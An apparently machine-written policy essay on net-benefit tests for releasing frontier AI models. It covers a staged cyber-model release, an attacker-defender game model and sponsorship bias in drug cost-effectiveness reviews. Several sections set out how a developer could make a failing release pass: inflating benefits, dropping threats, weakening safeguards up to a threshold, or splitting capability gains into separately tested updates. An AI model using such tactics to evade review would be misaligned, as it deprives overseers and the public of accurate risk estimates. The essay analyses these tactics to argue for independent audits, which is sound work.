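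For a model that is good at finding software flaws, staged release also gives defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues' model of attackers and defenders, estimates how long that head start should be. In it, a laboratory can give defenders its new AI for a chosen number of one-week rounds before releasing it to everyone else. Until then, attackers have only the previous generation. The laboratory can instead release the new AI to everyone at once or to nobody.

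In each round, both sides attempt one step on one flaw. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Attackers can also study a shipped repair to work out what the flaw was, then attack people who haven't installed the repair yet. A better AI raises the chance that each step succeeds, except shipping, which always takes one round, and installation, which AI doesn't speed up.

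A step with a 31% chance of success each round takes an average of 1/0.31, or 3.2, rounds. The times below are the sums of these averages across the steps for a single flaw, using the chances that Landolt and colleagues estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Rounds for attackers to write an exploit | Rounds for defenders to ship a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 |
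| Everyone | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When everyone gets the new AI, both sides become faster, but defenders fall from 1.5 rounds behind to 3.1. Defenders are ahead only when they alone have the new AI.

A longer head start prevents more damage, but a net-benefit rule also counts the losses from delay. Landolt and colleagues set this loss at 0.05 per round, where 1 is the damage from one round of attacks on an unrepaired flaw. With two flaws to repair, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, it lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and gives defenders a benefit of 3.48. Subtracting the loss from delay, 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, leaves a net benefit of 2.28.

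The 168-day figure is much less certain than the case for some head start. With only one flaw, the best head start is about 12 rounds. Nobody has measured how much is lost by delaying release, and Landolt and colleagues chose a value of 0.05 from the range in which a temporary hold is best. When they varied the estimated chances of success at random, a head start was the best choice in 95% of the 150 trials for Mythos Preview.

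Landolt and colleagues got those chances by giving test results to five simulated experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The random trials account for disagreement among the experts but not for mistakes they share, and they probably share many because they run on the same model.

Some of the other assumptions are cautious. For instance, the model's attackers care only about doing damage, not about what an attack costs them. The model also assumes that defenders can see exactly how far attackers have got. This is unrealistic, but Landolt and colleagues argue that it doesn't change which release policy is best. A bigger problem is that the model includes only one laboratory. If a rival released an equally capable AI after ten weeks, the head start would end then, whatever the first laboratory had planned.

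### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic began such a staged release on April 7, 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 selected partners under Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic said it hadn't released the model to the public because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. It was therefore waiting partly to learn more and partly for stronger safeguards to be built, which would reduce H itself. A calculation of the value of information covers only the benefit of learning more.

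The general release came on June 9, after 63 days, or nine rounds of the game. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5, blocked answers in high-risk areas of cybersecurity and biology and passed most such requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave the less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to vetted partners. In November, it did the same with Mythos 5.2, which is described as better at finding flaws in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

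So the actual head start was either much shorter than 24 rounds or already longer, depending on how well the filters work. It ended after nine weeks if attackers can easily get around the filters. Otherwise, defenders still had it after 31 weeks, at least against attackers who relied on Anthropic's models.

Finding flaws was much easier than repairing them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. The maintainers had repaired 75, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws of all levels of severity on its public dashboard. It had reported 5,087 of them, of which maintainers had repaired 629, or about 12%.

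In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity is more critical. He compares the 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's more detailed public ledger with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair because nobody could fix most of those flaws until Anthropic reported them. His evidence about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 by early November. Of those, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

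Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and he doubts that the danger was ever as great as the company suggested. But attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if defenders had repaired them in time, which was the purpose of the project. The counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the same months after an immediate public release.

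They do cast doubt on one assumption in the game, that a better AI helps defenders write and test repairs as well as find flaws. If it only helped them find flaws, defenders would need an average of 11.8 rounds to ship a repair and attackers with the older AI would need 11.7, so the defenders would lose their lead. The assumption may be more accurate for companies that repair their own code. Anthropic's business customers, for example, used a public model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

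A laboratory could therefore end a staged release when users have installed fixes for most of the serious flaws, instead of after a fixed number of weeks. It would probably have to pay for some of the repair work, because otherwise the date of the general release would depend on how quickly busy volunteers could finish it.

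## Who applies the rule and how it can be manipulated

Anthropic chose a staged release for Mythos Preview and decided when that stage should end. A drug company seeking NHS funding submits its evidence and proposes a price, but independent committees at NICE decide whether the drug is worth the money.

| Task | New drug in England | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates benefit and harm | Manufacturer | Laboratory |
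| Checks the estimates | Independent assessment group | Outside reviewers, usually by invitation |
| Sets the exchange rate | Ministers | Laboratory, usually without stating one |
| Decides | NICE committee | Laboratory's executives |
| Earns the revenue | Manufacturer | Laboratory |
| Loses most from a bad decision | Other NHS patients | The public, including people who never use the model |

The NHS has to pay for a drug that turns out to be poor value, so it has good reason to want someone to look for faults in the manufacturer's case. This scrutiny affects decisions. According to the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, the ratio NICE's committees based their decisions on was closer to the independent group's estimate in 55% of appraisals in 2023–24 and 70% in 2024–25. An AI laboratory doesn't have to convince a payer with opposing interests.

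### What sponsorship does to an analysis

*Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) compared 8,192 analyses published between 1976 and 2021, of which companies had wholly or partly funded 2,437. The cost-effectiveness ratio was below $50,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) in 78.1% of the company-funded analyses and 65.4% of the others. After adjustment for the disease and the study's design, the odds of a ratio below $50,000 were about twice as high with company funding. Where the new treatment was better and more expensive, company-funded ratios were 33% lower. A treatment estimated at $60,000 per QALY in an independent analysis might therefore be estimated at about $40,000 in a company-funded one, and pass a $50,000 threshold.

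This doesn't prove that sponsors distorted the results. Companies may mostly pay for analyses of products they expect to do well, and may not publish disappointing results. But Xie and Zhou found the difference in analyses built on economic models, and no significant difference in those based on patient data from a single trial. Modellers have many more assumptions to choose, and a sponsor can prefer favourable ones. This is a concern for AI because every estimate of catastrophic harm comes from modelling.

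*When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs and found that every company-sponsored study favoured the sponsor's statin, even over competing statins, although rival drugs can't all be better value than each other.

A Canadian study comes closer to identifying the cause because it compares two analyses of the same drugs. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* (Saluja, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) covers 73 uses of cancer drugs. For each use, the manufacturer submitted an economic model. A panel of independent economists then changed the assumptions it doubted and reran the model to get a low and a high cost-effectiveness ratio.

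| Whose ratio | Average, per QALY | Share below $100,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | $134,241 | 34% |
| Panel's low estimate | $166,382 | 22% |
| Panel's high estimate | $365,018 | 5% |

The two sides mostly agreed about the extra cost but disagreed about the extra health. The most common fault was an overly long time horizon, which appeared in 50 of the 73 cases. Some models assumed that patients would survive for 30 or 40 years, which neither the data nor doctors' experience made plausible. The panels might have been too harsh, but Saluja and colleagues think a consistent bias is unlikely because different academics reviewed different drugs. The wide gap between the panels' own estimates shows that independent experts don't know the right answer either.

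### Pricing up to the threshold

A manufacturer can also adjust the price instead of the analysis. Jena and Philipson (2009), in *Endogenous Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in Health Care Technology Adoption*, show why a fixed threshold encourages this. If a drug adds 0.5 QALYs and the threshold is £30,000 per QALY, the health service will pay up to £15,000 more than it pays for existing care. As long as the number of patients doesn't depend on the price, the company makes the most profit by charging that maximum, whether a course of treatment costs £100 or £10,000 to make. The drug's cost-effectiveness ratio then reflects the threshold rather than the cost of producing the health gain.

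Woods, Fox and Sculpher (2021), in *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals accruing to manufacturers*, calculate how pricing this way would affect patients. They assume the NHS could get a QALY elsewhere for £15,000. Paying the £15,000 premium therefore displaces a whole QALY to gain half of one. Once the patent expires, after ten years in their example, copies provide the full 0.5 QALY at almost no extra cost, but the total gain doesn't make up for the earlier losses until year 26. When they applied the method to 12 NICE appraisals, the results ranged from a loss equal to 160% of the health the drug could have provided to a gain of 94%.

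*The Value of Medical Innovation Versus Industry Rewards* reaches a much more favorable conclusion, that drug makers typically keep only about 6% of the value of their products. But it assumes that patients value a QALY at $450,000, and it doesn't count the care displaced by spending on those products.

The claim that companies price at the threshold has more support in theory than in evidence. Woods and colleagues assume it, and *Promoting population health through pharmaceutical policy*, a policy paper from York, describes it as typical. Outsiders can't easily count the drugs that fall just under the threshold because, as *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds* points out, the exact ratios that committees accept are confidential.

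Laboratories could do something similar with safeguards. In the invented release, the benefit was $2.15 billion and a catastrophe was valued at $1 trillion, so any added probability of catastrophe below 0.215% would pass. Suppose good safeguards had reduced the probability to 0.05%. The laboratory could then weaken them, perhaps to save money or to annoy fewer customers with refusals, until the probability reached 0.21%. The risk would have more than quadrupled, but the release would still pass with $50 million to spare. Requiring the laboratory to choose the option with the largest net benefit would prevent this.

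### Making a failing release pass

The hypothetical release fails the net-benefit test by $1.21 billion. A laboratory that wanted to release the model could reverse that result in several ways without making a claim that outsiders could prove false.

The laboratory could raise its estimate of the benefit. If it assumed that the model added 8% to the value Americans get from AI, instead of 5%, the estimated benefit would be $3.44 billion and the release would pass by $80 million. Nobody can measure that percentage before the release. The laboratory could instead repeat the Canadian manufacturers' mistake and compare a full year of benefit, $8.6 billion, with three months of danger. The release would then appear to have a net benefit of $5.24 billion.

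The laboratory could also shorten the list of threats. If it drops the case in which the tests have missed something and keeps the other two weights in a ratio of two to one, the expected net benefit becomes +$1.75 billion. It might even have a respectable reason for this, since the probability of that case is the hardest to estimate. The laboratory could also improve the result by measuring benefit against a world without the model and harm against a rival's model.

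A company can bias its assessment without acting in bad faith. In its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic followed up only with respondents whose answers implied a higher risk. Checking surprising answers is sensible, but if a company is surprised only by bad news, its corrections will all lower the estimated risk.

### Five updates that each pass

A laboratory can also split one capability gain across several releases. This helps only if the laboratory tests each update alone, without comparing it with the previous release.

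In the earlier example of a five-stage cyberattack, attackers have a 60% chance of success at each stage. They make 2,000 attempts a year and each success does $500,000 of damage, so each percentage point added to their overall chance of success costs $10 million a year. Suppose a laboratory releases five updates, each of which brings $16 million of benefit a year and raises the attackers' chance of success at a different stage to 70%. Harm is already measured in money, so v is 1.

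The first update raises the attackers' overall chance of success from 7.8% to 9.1%. That adds about $13 million of harm, and the update passes. If the laboratory tests each of the other updates on the original model, it gets the same result every time. But each new update makes the earlier ones more dangerous, because an attacker has to complete all five stages.

| Update | Benefit ($ million) | Harm if tested on the original model | Harm if tested with the earlier updates |
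|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Second | 16 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Third | 16 | 13.0 | 17.6 |
| Fourth | 16 | 13.0 | 20.6 |
| Fifth | 16 | 13.0 | 24.0 |
| **Total (before rounding)** | **80** | **64.8** | **90.3** |

Together, the five updates lose about $10 million, although all of them pass on the laboratory's figures, which put their combined value at about $15 million a year. If the laboratory had tested each update together with the earlier ones, it would have stopped after the second.

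Even if no one intends to avoid scrutiny, five modest updates might each fall short of the jump in capability that triggers a separate risk analysis under Anthropic's policy. The company's regular Risk Reports could still reveal the accumulated harm if each report measures change from a fixed starting point and not just from the previous report.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Even an honest calculation adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. In England, new drugs delivered 3.75 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) between 2000 and 2020 at a cost of £75 billion, according to an analysis by the University of York and others. The same money spent on existing services could have delivered 5 million QALYs. Unlike the patients who benefited from the drugs, most of those who went without other care can't know that they lost.

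In AI, the developer is among the main beneficiaries of release. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders would get a large part of the gain and only a tiny part of the risk. The company also could not compensate for a catastrophe that killed a million people. At the US value of a statistical life, that loss would be about seven times the $2 trillion valuation.

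A positive net benefit doesn't settle whether it is fair to impose a risk, as two hypothetical releases show. Each is worth $30 to each of 100 million users and is expected to kill 100 people. In the first, the risk is spread evenly over the users, so each has a 1 in 1 million chance of death. At $14.2 million per life, that risk costs each user $14.20, which is less than the $30 benefit. In the second, the risk falls entirely on 500,000 people who don't use the model. Each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of death, which costs them $2,840, and they get nothing in return.

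Both releases have a net benefit of $3 billion − $1.42 billion = +$1.58 billion, so the rule treats them as equally good. In the second case, the users' gains exceed everyone else's losses, but the rule doesn't require the users to compensate anyone, and no payment can compensate the people who die. A limit on each person's risk, such as the British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, would rule out the second release but not the first.

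The usual reply is that holding a model harms people too. If a model would help doctors diagnose a disease, some patients will die because of a three-month hold, and they didn't consent to the hold any more than bystanders consent to a release. This is a good reply to the view that holding a model is automatically blameless, and it is especially strong when attackers already have a comparable model and defenders don't.

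The argument that withholding a model also harms people is weaker as a defence of a particular release. People who lose from a delay can usually keep using the previous model or a competitor's, and most get the new one later. Many people also think that creating a danger for someone needs a better justification than failing to help them, although a laboratory that withholds a finished cure can't rely much on that distinction. Even though both choices harm some people, that is no reason to leave the decision to a company that earns money only from releasing the model.

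### Checks on the calculation

Outsiders can test a net-benefit calculation only if they have access to it. The Canadian panels could correct the manufacturers' time horizons because they had the manufacturers' models and could rerun them. Anthropic's Risk Reports don't provide a net-benefit calculation that reviewers can rerun. METR could dispute particular risk estimates, but its reviews didn't address the claimed benefits.

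The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides a stronger check on harm. Companies that sign it must assess at least four kinds of risk in their most capable models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, which makes a narrow list of threats harder to defend. They have to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and normally have to involve independent evaluators, so the office could test the harm estimate, H. But the code doesn't require companies to state the benefit in money (B) or the value placed on harm (v), so the office couldn't check B − vH from the required documents alone.

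California's SB 53 mostly checks procedure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Exaggerating a model's benefits wouldn't break that prohibition, even though overstating benefits by $1 billion distorts a net-benefit calculation as much as understating harms by the same amount.

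The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, adds outside auditors. (Super intelligence is the administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. The auditor's job doesn't include judging whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, but an audit could still improve the estimate of H. If an auditor had discovered that Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests were off for its contractors, the company would not have relied on a rating that was too low.

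The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will also be hiring the people who judge them, which is a concern given the research on sponsored analyses.

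Government evaluators don't depend on the laboratories for their income. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports agreements that let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An executive order in June also called for classified tests of cyber capabilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. These tests provide independent evidence for estimating H, but they measure a model's capabilities rather than the value of releasing it. The public may not learn much from them. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported in August that there was no plan yet to publish the details of a framework for prelaunch government reviews.

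The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for not stating the prerequisites for its audits and comparable reports. An audit of net benefit would also require the laboratory to submit a working model of B and H, with its comparator, its list of threats and every release since a fixed date. A body that the laboratory neither chose nor paid would then change the doubtful assumptions, rerun the model and report a range, as the Canadian panels did.

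Some inputs, such as how an attacker might get past a particular safeguard, would be too dangerous to publish, but the body could still publish its verdict. NICE, for example, keeps the exact ratio for a drug confidential but reports whether it fell below, within or above the threshold range.
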